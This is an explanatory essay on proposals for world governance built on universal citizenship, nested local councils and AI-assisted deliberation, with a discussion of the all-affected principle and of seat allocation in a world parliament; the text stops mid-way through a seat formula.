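# World governance with universal citizenship, local councils and AI advice: proposals, evidence and objections

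## What the proposals say and what they would change

Global governance means the rules and bodies people use to handle problems that cross borders, such as pandemics, trade disputes and the spread of dangerous technology. Governments do most of this work today, through treaties and joint organisations such as the United Nations (UN). Over the past decade, several writers have proposed changing who takes part. Their proposals draw on three ideas. Everyone affected by a decision would have a standing role in making it, whatever country they live in. Small local councils would connect, level by level, to a body for the whole world. Artificial intelligence (AI) would help very large groups discuss questions and foresee the long-term consequences of their choices.

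A person can accept any one of the three ideas (universal citizenship, local councils and AI advice) and reject the other two, and most published proposals contain only one or two of them. How much difference each would make depends on who has a vote now.

### Who votes now

Any "peace-loving" state that accepts the obligations of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, can apply to join. Individuals, cities, companies and peoples without a state cannot, although the Charter opens with the words "We the peoples". Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so India, with more than 1.4 billion inhabitants, has the same voting power as Tuvalu, with about ten thousand. Decisions on peace and security, the budget and the admission of new members need a two-thirds majority, while most others need a simple majority. According to the United Nations'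 *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, delegates negotiate most resolutions beforehand and adopt them without a vote.

The Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members. On most other matters it can only make recommendations. The Security Council, a body of fifteen states, makes decisions on peace and security that every UN member has agreed to carry out. The Assembly elects ten of the fifteen for two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and any one of them can veto a decision on anything but procedure by voting against it. A 1950 resolution allows the Assembly to take up a matter that a veto has blocked, but it can still only recommend action.

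Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, a member state outside the Security Council may join a discussion there, without a vote, when the Council considers that state's interests "specially" affected. The present order therefore already includes a limited version of the proposals' idea that affected parties should take part, but it applies only to states, and the Council itself judges which of them are affected.

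Individuals have no vote in this system. They can influence it only through their own government, if that government listens. *Reimagining Global Cooperation*, a brochure from Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, also objects that authoritarian governments have the same standing as elected ones, that elected governments speak mainly for the people who voted for them, and that some stateless peoples have nobody to speak for them.

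### Governance without a government

A world government would be a single authority able to make and enforce binding law over the whole world. None has ever existed, and the UN is not one. Governance is a looser term. *Our Global Neighborhood* (Commission on Global Governance, 1995) gives a widely used definition, which covers everything that people and organisations, official or private, do to "manage their common affairs". Its examples start with neighbours who form a co-operative to install and maintain a water pipe.

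The distinction matters because governance can succeed without a government. Koenig-Archibugi (2019) gives ozone damage, the spread of financial crises and bans on certain weapons as examples of what states manage without a world authority. Democracy Without Borders criticises the same system because governments usually negotiate treaties by consensus, which lets each of them delay or dilute the text, and because few treaties include any means of enforcement. The group concludes that the world needs a constitution and a parliament. Few supporters of world government want to abolish states, though. Medieval writers imagined one emperor over all lesser rulers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern writers have generally wanted gradual changes to global institutions.

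All four proposals below would start with voluntary participation, and none would begin as a world government. Their designers have quite different long-term goals.

### Four proposals

*AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour, 2018) makes the most elaborate use of AI among the proposals. It was one of three winners of the New Shape Prize, a contest to redesign global governance that the Stockholm-based Global Challenges Foundation launched in November 2016. The contest drew 2,702 entries, according to Evanoff, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations. The foundation paid each winner $600,000, which Democracy Without Borders compared with the $5 million originally announced for the prize.

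Under the design, each person would hold a verified digital identity on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers so that no single party can secretly alter it. People could use this identity to submit proposals anonymously, such as a carbon-tracking scheme or a trade rule. AI tools would check each proposal's facts, improve its language and suggest a better structure while other users debated it. People could then test its effects on budgets and compare it with rival proposals in a simulated city, country or world kept up to date with live data. A "ministry of ideas" would collect the most popular proposals and pass them to citizens' parliaments at city, country and world level. These parliaments would use liquid democracy, in which people can vote directly or lend their vote on a particular issue to someone else and later take it back. A separate parliament of mayors would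 propose laws, but only with majority support from the residents of their cities, as measured by a continuous opinion poll.

Citizens would decide, and AI would draft, simulate and look for points of agreement between opposed groups. Zanganehpour rules out proposals that would marginalise ethnic or other groups, and he would also use AI to help moderate the platforms by picking out keywords and derogatory content. This job gets much less attention in the text, but it would give the software some influence over what reaches the debate, and arguably more power than any of its other jobs.

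Zanganehpour openly intends the new bodies to start in special zones, then compete with existing institutions and eventually replace them. He offers little evidence that they would work. He expects decisions a thousand times faster and a thousand times cheaper than today's, but gives no calculation for either figure. His main evidence comes from citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands. He writes that their members trusted the process and so accepted results they had opposed. Those were small groups that met in person over many months, so they don't show whether the same trust would form among millions of anonymous users online. He also founded and runs Swae, which sells software for gathering proposals, and he models the design's drafting tool on it.

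A losing entry in the same contest, written by a group from several continents that Miki Kashtan convened, took almost the opposite approach. In *Apart and Together* (Kashtan, 2021), she calls the system "low-tech" and complains that the winners offered technology without radical change. The basic unit is a local circle that includes everybody in a place and decides unanimously, with the help of a trained facilitator. When a decision has effects beyond the locality, the circle unanimously picks a representative to a wider circle, and so on up to a Global Coordinating Circle. Councils that send delegates upward in this way are called nested councils. Representatives at every level still answer to their home circle, and if it recalls them, they lose every other seat as well.

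Two kinds of temporary circle would take the harder questions. For problems that need research, a lottery would choose the members, who would speak only for themselves and could consult experts and the public. For problems involving mistrust or unequal power, organisers would invite people because of their roles. On climate change, Kashtan wants the heads of energy companies to meet with Pacific Islanders, activists and politicians. To start the system, a group of people with moral authority, such as Nobel laureates and religious leaders, would assemble 5,000 randomly selected people from around the world to name the most pressing issues. The group would hand over its role once the global circle was ready.

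The plan relies on goodwill and uses no coercion. Its boldest feature is that decisions must be unanimous, which in effect gives every participant the veto that five states hold in the Security Council. Kashtan is betting that people with no easy way out will work towards a solution that satisfies everyone, whereas majority rule would let them settle for outvoting someone. The record of treaty-making by consensus gives some reason to doubt this, but diplomats at a treaty conference arrive with instructions and can walk away, and Kashtan's circles would aim to change both conditions. Nobody has tried this at anything near a global scale.

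Kashtan also warns others in this field that unless people change how they make decisions, a new global body will centralise power further and strip smaller states of the little autonomy they have left.

The third design, Hybrid Leadership Councils, is far closer to present practice. It has one council for each of five problems: the environment and climate, armed conflict, poverty and inequality, population growth, and the inclusion of women. Each council has an assembly of organisations in four groups (states, businesses, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations), each with a quarter of the votes. Each group nominates perhaps four of its members to the council, and the whole assembly confirms or rejects them. The council sets general plans, committees turn the plans into programmes, and regional groups carry them out with local partners and advisers. The assembly meets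 every three to five years and can amend a plan but not block it.

Participation is voluntary. If a government objects to a project, the council takes the project to another country. This makes the scheme the easiest of the four to start but the weakest against a party that does not want to co-operate. It also gives individual voters no new power, because organisations hold all the seats and the people who live with a project can only advise on it. The scheme does not use AI as a tool or include it among the five problems.

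Chowdhury's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* (2026) makes an argument about method and leaves the institutions mostly open. He writes that governments relied on growth and trade to keep the peace after the Second World War, and that this approach cannot settle who should bear the costs of a warming climate. Markets measure what people are willing to pay, and elections measure what people prefer only occasionally and within a single country. Neither lets people in different countries reason together about a shared limit. He thinks deliberation can do that, but that it has not worked at scale.

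Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, might help with scale. Chowdhury would have them summarise arguments across large groups, organise complicated information and map where people agree. He calls this "infrastructure" and would not let the models make decisions. Many global choices involve deep uncertainty, which means experts cannot agree on how to model the problem or on the probabilities of outcomes. He would therefore have people compare how a policy fares across several plausible futures instead of asking the models for one authoritative forecast. He asks for public ownership standards and transparency, since the same tools could strengthen whoever already has power. But he does not specify who would sit on which body or whether anyone would have to act on the results. His most definite suggestion is that existing international bodies could use such tools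 to run consultations, which would leave final decisions with the governments that make them now.

| Proposal | Standing role for everyone affected | Local councils linked to a global level | AI that helps people deliberate or foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanganehpour | Yes, for anyone with a verified identity | Partly: three levels of parliament, but no delegates between them | Yes, for both |
| Kashtan | Yes, through the local circle | Yes | Hardly: one optional online tool |
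| Hybrid Leadership Councils | No: organisations hold the seats | Partly: regional groups carry out plans from above | No |
| Chowdhury | Partly: wide participation, but no fixed right to it | No | Yes, mainly for deliberation |

Only Zanganehpour comes close to all three, and his proposal is weakest on how the levels connect. He and Kashtan also disagree less about technology than Kashtan's complaint suggests. The only tool Kashtan names is pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and software groups people who voted similarly. Zanganehpour names the same site as the model for his AI-supported deliberation.

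### Why AI makes the question more pressing

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI systems. They and their governments decide what to build, how carefully to test it and who may use it, and these decisions affect people in every country. Democracy Without Borders counts AI among the technologies that pose global risks, partly because autonomous systems make human control and accountability harder to ensure. Under the order described above, outsiders have little influence over these decisions. The UN General Assembly can make recommendations, a new UN scientific panel gives advice on AI, and governments discuss it in a new regular UN dialogue. The Security Council could in principle make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

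AI also differs from climate change and pandemics because the institutions in some of these proposals would have to govern it while using it to govern. A world assembly that relied on a language model to summarise its debates would probably depend on one of the companies whose conduct it was debating. Chowdhury favours public ownership of the tools, which would reduce that dependence if public bodies could build or run good enough models.

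### An invented case: the data centre by the river

The following case is invented. A company plans to build one of the world's largest data centres, a complex of buildings full of computers, on a riverbank outside a small town. It will train a single AI model there and then offer that model to users in every country. The decision touches at least these parties:

- **The neighbours**, who may gain jobs and tax revenue and may also get noise and higher electricity bills.
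- **The river** and what lives in it, because the site will draw water for cooling and may return some of it warmer.
- **Workers abroad**, such as a translator on another continent whose clients switch to the model.
- **Users**, who will rely on the model's answers without being able to check how the company tested it.
- **Future people**, who will live with the emissions and with whatever the model makes possible.
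- **Perhaps the AI itself**, if such a system has interests of its own, which nobody can yet settle.

Currently, local officials grant the building permit, the national government sets the rules on power, water and perhaps the model, and the company's directors decide what to train. The neighbours can vote for the local officials and the national government, but the translator can't vote for either.

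The four proposals would treat the case very differently. Under Zanganehpour's design, the translator could propose a rule for such models and vote on it in the world parliament, although no existing authority would have to obey the result at first. Kashtan would have the head of the company meet with townspeople and foreign workers until they all agreed. If the company refused to agree, the old permit would presumably stand. A Hybrid Leadership Council on the environment might consider the river but would have no authority over the model. The company could join the council's assembly and vote as a business. Chowdhury's tools could help a regulator take in the views of a million people, but the regulator would still make the decision. None of the four proposals gives the river, people not yet born or the AI a seat or a vote.

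## The principle that everyone affected should have a say

Under present law, the translator abroad has no vote on the data centre by the river, while Zanganehpour's design would offer a vote to anyone in the world with a verified identity. Choosing between such arrangements requires deciding who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part in a given democratic decision. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A strict reading of this principle may give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly every decision.

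### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

Suppose the town plans a referendum on the data centre, and people living downstream ask to take part. The town could hold a preliminary vote on whether to admit them, but the organisers would first have to decide whether the downstream people can vote in it, and either decision would prejudge the question. Another vote, on who should take part in the preliminary one, would have the same problem.

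Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan set it out in a 1983 essay and concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, because a group must exist before it can make decisions democratically. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier accepted that every people may define itself, even if it excludes some residents because of their sex, race or religion. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) repeats the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection that, on Schumpeter's view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and nobody could call the American South undemocratic for excluding Black people from the electorate.

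If those exclusions were undemocratic, democracy includes values as well as a method, and people can use those values to judge who ought to vote. Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, an article with the same title as Song's, similarly accuses Whelan of overlooking the difference between democracy as an ideal and as a way of making decisions. This deals with the logical puzzle, but a practical one remains, because somebody must still draw up the first electoral roll without an electorate's authorisation.

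Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, distinguishes three boundaries: who takes part in a decision, which territory and people it applies to, and which issues are on the agenda. Oxford's city council, for instance, can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. When a decision affects outsiders, the decision-makers could therefore narrow its reach or hand the issue to a different body instead of admitting them.

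### From equal consideration to a right to take part

The idea behind the all-affected principle is old. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), the introduction to a collection of essays for and against the principle, quotes Justinian's code of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Dahl stated the modern version in 1970 and applied it only to governments. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward consequences. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections.

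The argument for the principle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone's interests deserve equal consideration.
2. A group's decision can help or harm people outside the group.
3. Decision-makers tend to neglect or misjudge the interests of people who have no say.
4. Therefore, everyone whose interests a decision affects has a right to take part in making it.

Few democrats would deny the first two premises, so the argument depends mostly on the third. The usual example is parliaments elected only by men, which made laws that deeply affected women. A more recent example is the Gates Foundation's gift of about $100 million for AIDS treatment in Botswana, which Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss in Fung and Gray's collection. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality grew and deaths of mothers rose sharply. Some critics think the programme's high pay drew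 doctors and other health workers away from primary care, and the people who suffered had little opportunity to influence it. If the critics are right about the cause, the foundation's good intentions did not prevent the harm.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker. A job candidate usually has more at stake than anyone on the selection committee, yet nobody thinks the candidate should sit on it. Miller uses this case to argue that people can generally demand due consideration of their interests, which may or may not require a place among the decision-makers. He adds that a place might achieve little, since the existing majority can outvote the newcomers and may even harden its position against them. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, also distinguishes who should decide from how they should decide. In her example, someone choosing a spouse ought to be sensitive to a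 rejected suitor's feelings but need not give the suitor a vote.

Supporters usually reply that the principle operates only within the limits of individual and group rights, including the right to choose a spouse or hire staff. This answers the objection about the suitor, but it means that something other than affected interests settles who has authority. Valentini also draws on her own experience. In 2016 she was an Italian living in Britain, and could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, yet she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. This was, she argues, because Britain could easily have included long-term European residents and was changing the terms on which they had moved there. She recognises that these are one person's intuitions, but plenty of people in her position shared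 them.

Having a say can also mean less than having a vote. Fung and Gray include speaking at a public hearing, protesting, being represented by a trade union, and even a legal duty on officials to review how their decisions affect others. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire". If a decision harms people who had no influence over it, something may have gone wrong, and it's worth finding out what. The modest version is easy to accept, partly because a duty to review effects is so close to the due consideration that Miller already grants.

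The case for something stronger looks better for a public decision like the data centre than it does for hiring. A selection committee is supposed to find the best candidate, and candidates' votes would spoil its impartiality. A government has no comparable standard for deciding how much river water a translator's livelihood is worth, and the people harmed by the decision know things about that harm that the government doesn't.

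### How "affected" can come to mean everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle furthest, in a 2007 article. His argument starts from the difficulty of working out whom a decision affects.

Giving a vote only to the people a decision actually affects fails as a rule for drawing up an electoral roll, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Suppose the translator loses clients if the town approves the data centre but is unaffected if the town refuses. The translator's right to vote would then depend on the result of the vote. Goodin calls this reading of the principle incoherent.

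We can fix this by counting everyone who would fare differently depending on which option is chosen. The translator is then affected whichever side wins, because approval and refusal lead to different lives. This seems right, and it removes the circularity as long as the list of options stays fixed.

Who is affected by a vote depends on the question on the ballot. Which riverbank to build on concerns the valley, but whether to train the model at all concerns the translator. Whoever frames the question can in effect choose the electorate, so Goodin extends the vote to people affected by questions that might have been on the ballot. This is his strongest point against a purely local vote, because leaving an issue off the agenda is a way to exclude people.

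His last stage removes every remaining limit and includes in the demos anyone who might be affected by, in the words Song quotes, "any possible outcome of any possible question" on any possible ballot. Practically everyone on Earth could then vote on everything. This goes too far, because a town council might conceivably put foreign wages on its ballot, but it has no power over them, so the vote would threaten nobody. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower demos of people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. For the town council, that would mean roughly the valley. For a national government able to license or forbid the model, it would include the translator, and for a great power it might still include much of the world. But earlier decisions created that legal authority,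 mostly without consulting outsiders, so a little of the boundary problem returns.

Including too many people would also do harm. Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection, points out that minorities such as the Navajo in the United States may lack the votes to protect their interests in a larger electorate. The town would have the same problem if the whole world voted on its drinking water. Jennifer Rubenstein makes explicit the other half of the principle, that people whom a decision does not affect should have no influence over it.

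### People whom a rule binds

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a rule binds or an institution coerces. A translator who loses clients to a machine is affected, but nobody has threatened the translator with punishment. Supporters of the principle think threats need special justification because they put one person under another's will.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that even this narrower idea gives foreigners a say in a state's border policy. He starts from Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy, which requires adequate mental capacities, an adequate range of options and independence from the will of others. Coercion sometimes damages the first two and always invades the third. Abizadeh holds that a democratic state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a political process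 in which they can actually take part. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, both physically, when guards turn people back, and through the threat of penalties, so he concludes that a state may not settle its border policy alone. His argument does not require open borders. The border between Ontario and Manitoba is open, but it interests Abizadeh because federal institutions set the policy jointly.

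Critics have attacked the second premise and the scope of the first. Miller's *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) distinguishes coercion from prevention, arguing that closing off one option restricts freedom without necessarily undermining autonomy. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues instead that states owe democratic legitimation only to people who are subject to their coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. Song, who rejects Abizadeh's conclusion on other grounds, doubts that consent can separate citizens from outsiders, since most citizens never chose to live under their state either. Miller's distinction seems more promising, but it works best for migrants with other acceptable places to go, since a refugee with nowhere else to go may lose far more than one option.

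There is a similar dispute about laws that apply abroad. Many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks against them, wherever they do it. In his 2024 essay *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin infers that a great many foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws. Miller replies that being subject to a law counts only when it shapes a person's life, and that few non-Americans knew they were liable to such charges in the United States. He thinks states that legislate too widely should stop doing so instead of enlarging their electorates. Valentini objects that she was fully subject to Britain's law on theft even though she was never going to steal anything there. Miller could answer that this law also protected her property and that she lived under thousands of others like it. But then being subject to the law has to mean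 living under a whole legal system, and the principle doesn't cover many disputes about a single law.

The principle is sometimes too narrow. A residents' association that decides to plant trees and repaint buildings coerces nobody, but Miller still thinks every resident should be able to take part.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Both principles leave open how much say each person should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to what a person has at stake. One person, one vote would be a special case, suitable for general elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal across everything a government does. People with no stake in a decision would have no vote on it, which also supports leaving local matters to local people.

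They support this by appealing to respect and autonomy, and also with a theorem. Suppose that, for any two options, each person's vote is weighted by how much the choice between them affects that person's interests. If everyone votes according to their interests, the winners' gains must add up to more than the losers' losses, so the winning option satisfies interests more in total. Because this places every option on a single scale, majorities can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

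In a hypothetical example, ten voters face a yes-or-no choice about the data centre. Two assessors agree about everyone's stakes except the translator's. One expects the translator to lose their career, and the other expects them to find similar work within a year.

| Voters | Their vote | Equal votes | Weights, first assessor | Weights, second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six townspeople hoping for jobs | Yes | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
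| Three householders beside the site | No | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| One translator abroad | No | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **Result** | | **Yes, 6 to 4** | **No, 14 to 12** | **Yes, 12 to 11** |

The data centre fails under one assessor and passes under the other, even though no voter changed sides. Better forecasts would settle only some of this disagreement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing instead of money, based on a theory of social justice that may give priority to people who are badly off. Suppose the weights use the square root of each person's well-being. A fall from 9 to 4 then counts as much as a fall from 100 to 81, because each lowers the square root by one, although the second loss is nearly four times as large. Two honest assessors who agree on the facts could therefore reach opposite results if they disagree about justice.

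Asking voters to state their own stakes would not help because, as Goodin notes, they would have every reason to exaggerate. One alternative is to give everyone the same number of points each year to spread across issues as they like. Goodin prefers plain equal votes for representatives who handle many kinds of business, so that a person with little at stake in one matter has more in another. He concedes that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A world authority for AI would also have a single purpose.

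Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that votes are still needed when stakes can be measured, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. The householders clearly care about the site, but some of them may want the jobs. Equal voting can also approximate the weighted result by accident. For example, a 40% minority with high stakes beats a 60% majority with low stakes if the whole minority votes and more than a third of the majority stays at home.

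Exact weights are probably impossible to set for any large public decision. The idea is stronger as a criticism of present arrangements, because people with more at stake often have less power. Thomas Christiano's essay in Fung and Gray's collection gives the example of a poor worker who has less bargaining power than a restaurant because the worker needs the job far more than the restaurant needs that worker.

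### Keeping the demos within the state

If the right to vote on a question depends on being affected by it, each question needs its own electorate. The data centre's water permit, its power supply and the model would each need a separate list of voters. Song predicts that people would spend most of their political energy fighting over who may vote. Ian Shapiro, who supports the principle, replies that courts already work out whom an action has harmed when they hear claims for damages. But courts usually do this after the harm, for a few parties at a time, and Song expects it to be much harder for policies that cross borders.

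Her deeper worry is about equality. Voters are political equals only if they have the rights, information and resources to influence the outcome, and the better off will pay for that only if they feel some solidarity with the others. She doubts that strangers who form an electorate only once will feel any. She therefore wants states to remain the main unit of democracy, because they enforce rights, their people have come to trust one another, and their representatives know in advance whom they answer to. Miller also looks for units that favour equality and solidarity. He expects that these will often be existing states, though the same test can justify moving a border.

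The evidence on size is mixed. Voter turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, but it differs mainly between very small countries and all the rest, which supports small units more than it supports states the size of India. A 2006 statistical analysis found larger countries slightly more democratic on some measures. Song discounts it because one of the indexes rated Switzerland fully democratic in the 1840s, when no Swiss woman could vote. She is right about the index, but its flaw is not evidence against large electorates.

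Existing states also have a boundary problem, because most of their borders were not settled by a fair vote. Goodin quotes Whelan's remark that a community's decisions rest on earlier and "inescapably undemocratic" ones. Goodin defends territory on the grounds that neighbours once had the most frequent, varied, deep and certain dealings with each other, so living nearby was a good proxy for having a shared stake. Trade, war and modern communications have made proximity a poor guide to who shares a stake.

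Goodin's 2024 essay proposes keeping local matters local and having a higher tier of limited government handle decisions with effects across borders, with one vote for each person affected. This is much milder than a worldwide vote on everything. The higher tier's electorate would not change with every question, which answers the objection about stability. The proposal doesn't answer Song's objection about solidarity, and someone would still have to decide which matters cross borders.

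Song and Miller would rather give outsiders a voice. Miller has suggested that representatives of an affected country should be able to address another country's legislature without voting there. Philippe Schmitter would go further and have pairs of countries exchange seats in parliament, possibly with votes on some issues. Song admits that powerful states might treat such visitors as tokens, and outsiders would still depend on their own governments to speak for them.

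### Who gets a say on the data centre

Suppose a national government must decide whether the company may build the site and train the model there. The table covers only living people, because the river, future generations and the AI would need someone to speak for them.

| People | All-affected | All-subjected | In proportion to stakes | State-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Vote | Vote | Heavy vote each | Vote, if citizens |
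| Other citizens | Vote, if the site or model affects them | Vote | Mostly light votes | Vote |
| The translator abroad | Vote | No vote, unless a law on the model reaches abroad | Possibly heavier than a neighbour's | No vote, perhaps a voice |
| Users abroad | Vote | No vote, unless a law on the model reaches abroad | Light vote each | No vote, perhaps a voice |

Weighting votes protects a small group with a lot to lose only up to a point, because many small votes can still add up to a majority. If the town has 10,000 people with a weight of one each, and 100 million users abroad each have a thousandth of that, the users outweigh the town by ten to one. With equal votes, the ratio would be ten thousand to one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that so many issues now have worldwide consequences that their principle calls for some kind of world government.

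Much of the conflict would ease if the government split the decision. The valley could decide on the building, the noise and the water, and a wider body could decide whether and how anyone may train such a model. Miller's point about the agenda and Goodin's higher tier both lead toward this split. The two decisions would still overlap, because a model that the wider body approves needs a site on some community's river. A valley that refuses the building may therefore stop the model, at least until the company finds another river.

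Dahl's version of the principle covers only governments, but here the company's directors choose what to train. Terry Macdonald, writing about mining and other supply chains in Fung and Gray's collection, observes that local and national governments are often more beholden to the companies than to their own citizens. She would let affected communities bypass their governments and help regulate the firms directly. If a government did the company's bidding, a vote in its elections would be worth very little to the translator.

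## Universal citizenship for human beings

Universal citizenship would give everyone a political status that comes from common institutions and does not depend on any one government. Most supporters want it to add to national citizenship, much as citizenship of the European Union (EU) does.

### What the status would confer

Democracy Without Borders' *What is Global Citizenship?*, an educational brochure, divides citizenship into membership of a community, a legal status, rights and participation. Membership and status are easy to define at world level, since the community is humanity and every human being has the status. Rights and participation need institutions that mostly do not exist.

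The central right is a vote for representatives who deal with global questions directly, without national governments in between. *One Earth, One Politics* (Leckie and Rueda, 2025) would extend this vote to everyone over sixteen. A second right is legal standing, the ability to bring a court case in one's own name. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, but the European Court of Human Rights offers a working regional model because it already hears complaints from individuals against 46 states. *One Earth, One Politics* would also protect citizens by having global institutions step in as a last resort if a state seriously failed its people.

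Duties are the least developed part of proposals for universal citizenship. The brochure notes that states now attach few duties to citizenship itself, apart from military service or compulsory voting in some places. World citizens would presumably have to pay some tax and obey global law. Leckie and Rueda would also limit how much each person may consume, which is more than most states require.

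Several familiar ideas resemble this status but lack its main feature, a share in making global rules. States already owe human rights to everyone on their territory, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights limits the right to take part in government to a person's own country, and enforcement rests mostly with states. Open borders would let the translator move to the town by the river, whereas world citizenship could leave states in control of who settles. EU citizenship combines free movement with a vote for the European Parliament. Schools and charities call anyone who cares about distant people a "global citizen", an honorary title that no institution has to recognise.

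Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot, tried to claim universal citizenship on his own. He renounced his US citizenship in Paris in 1948, declared himself a citizen of the world, and later founded an organisation that sells a "World Passport". A few border officials have stamped it, but most states reject it. The passport looks like proof of legal status, but no institution backs that status, and it does not let its holder vote for any representatives. Davis also made himself stateless, and no state is legally bound to admit a stateless person. This is a good reason to add universal citizenship to national citizenship rather than replace it.

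### Citizens of a state and of the world

The main theory behind such proposals is cosmopolitan democracy, which the British political theorist David Held and the Italian theorist Daniele Archibugi developed in the 1990s. Held argued that people have autonomy only if they share control over the decisions that shape their lives. Many of those decisions now come from international bodies, foreign governments and markets, so democracy within each state is no longer enough to secure autonomy. Held concluded that people need citizenship at every level where such decisions are made: in their city, state, region and the world.

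This is close to the all-affected principle, but Held proposed standing levels of government rather than a new electorate for every question. He set three tests for deciding which level should handle an issue: how many people it affects across borders, how severely it affects them, and whether a lower level could deal with it adequately. Under all three tests, decisions about the river's water would stay with the valley, while rules for training very large AI models would probably move to a higher level.

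Archibugi distinguishes democracy within states, between states and at world level, and argues that progress at one level can come before progress at the others. He and Held both wanted something looser than a world state, but Held's long-term plan included courts open to individuals, a global parliament and a gradual transfer of military force to regional and global bodies. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, list Held among scholars who disown world government while proposing something quite like it. The criticism seems fair for his long-term plan, but less fair for the early steps.

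### From an advisory assembly to a world parliament

The early step with the most support is a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, a body of parliamentarians that would advise the UN and gradually gain powers. Planners of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, considered a similar body in the 1920s. Democracy Without Borders launched the current campaign in 2007. By December 2025 more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had backed it, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*.

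The Global Governance Forum's recent *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, part of a project to replace the 1945 Charter, describes in detail an assembly whose members would take no instructions from their governments. Most of the assembly's decisions would be recommendations, but states would have to report what they had done about them. The assembly would also approve the UN's budget. It and the General Assembly could together override a Security Council veto if two-thirds of each body agreed. They could bind states only in an emergency that threatened the survival of all or part of humanity, and only if four-fifths of each body agreed.

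Supporters expect the assembly to develop as the European Parliament did. It began in 1952 with members appointed by national parliaments, and voters first elected it directly in 1979. Successive treaties then turned it from a mostly advisory body into one that makes law jointly with governments. But every member state had to agree to each increase in its powers.

As of 2026, the UN parliamentary assembly is still a proposal. The UNPA Campaign's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* describes a declaration asking governments to consider one. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand and former head of the UN's development programme, said in September 2025 that she found the concept attractive. A much smaller forum already exists. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2026), an association of national parliaments, counted about 141 parliamentarians from 46 countries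 at its two-day hearing at the UN in February, but its resolutions have no authority there. The General Assembly could create an advisory assembly by itself, but an assembly with the powers in the draft charter would require an amendment to the UN Charter, ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

### How many seats each country would get

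India has about 1.46 billion people and Iceland about 400,000, a ratio of roughly 3,650 to one. How many seats each should have in a world parliament depends on whether the parliament represents people or states.

| Rule | India's seats for each Icelandic seat | Weight of one Icelander, if one Indian counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 3,650 | 1 |
| Square root of population | about 60 | about 60 |
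| Global Governance Forum's draft | 8.5 (17 seats to 2) | about 430 |
| One state, one vote | 1 | 3,650 |

One person, one vote has the simplest justification, which is that nobody's interests matter less because they live in a large country. In a parliament of 600, however, India would have about 107 seats and Iceland about a thirtieth of one. The parliament would need more than 20,000 members for Iceland to have its own seat, so small countries would have to share representatives. India and China together would hold over a third of the seats.

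A one-state, one-vote rule treats global law as an agreement between political communities, each of which must carry it out. The rule protects small peoples from being permanently outvoted, but it also creates the inequality shown in the last row of the table.

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946. India has about 3,650 times Iceland's population, so it would get about 60 times as many seats, 60 being roughly the square root of 3,650. Iceland would still have about 60 times as many seats per person. Penrose's argument that this is fair assumes that each country's delegation votes as a block, following its national majority, so a voter matters only by tipping the national result. If people voted independently, as if tossing coins, the chance of tipping it would fall with the square root of the number of voters. An Indian would then be about 60 times less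 likely than an Icelander to tip the national vote, and India's additional seats would exactly make up for this.

Both assumptions look weak for a world parliament. Members who take no instructions and join parties across borders would not vote in national blocks. Real voters respond to the same news and leaders, so large electorates come close to a tie much less often than they would if each person voted by coin toss. If the spread of likely results is about the same in large and small countries, one voter's chance of deciding the result is inversely proportional to the number of voters. Penrose's reasoning would then give India 3,650 times as many seats as Iceland.

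The Global Governance Forum's draft favours small states far more than Penrose did. It uses the 2.5th root of population:

seats = 0.0037 × population^(1/2.5), with a minimum of two

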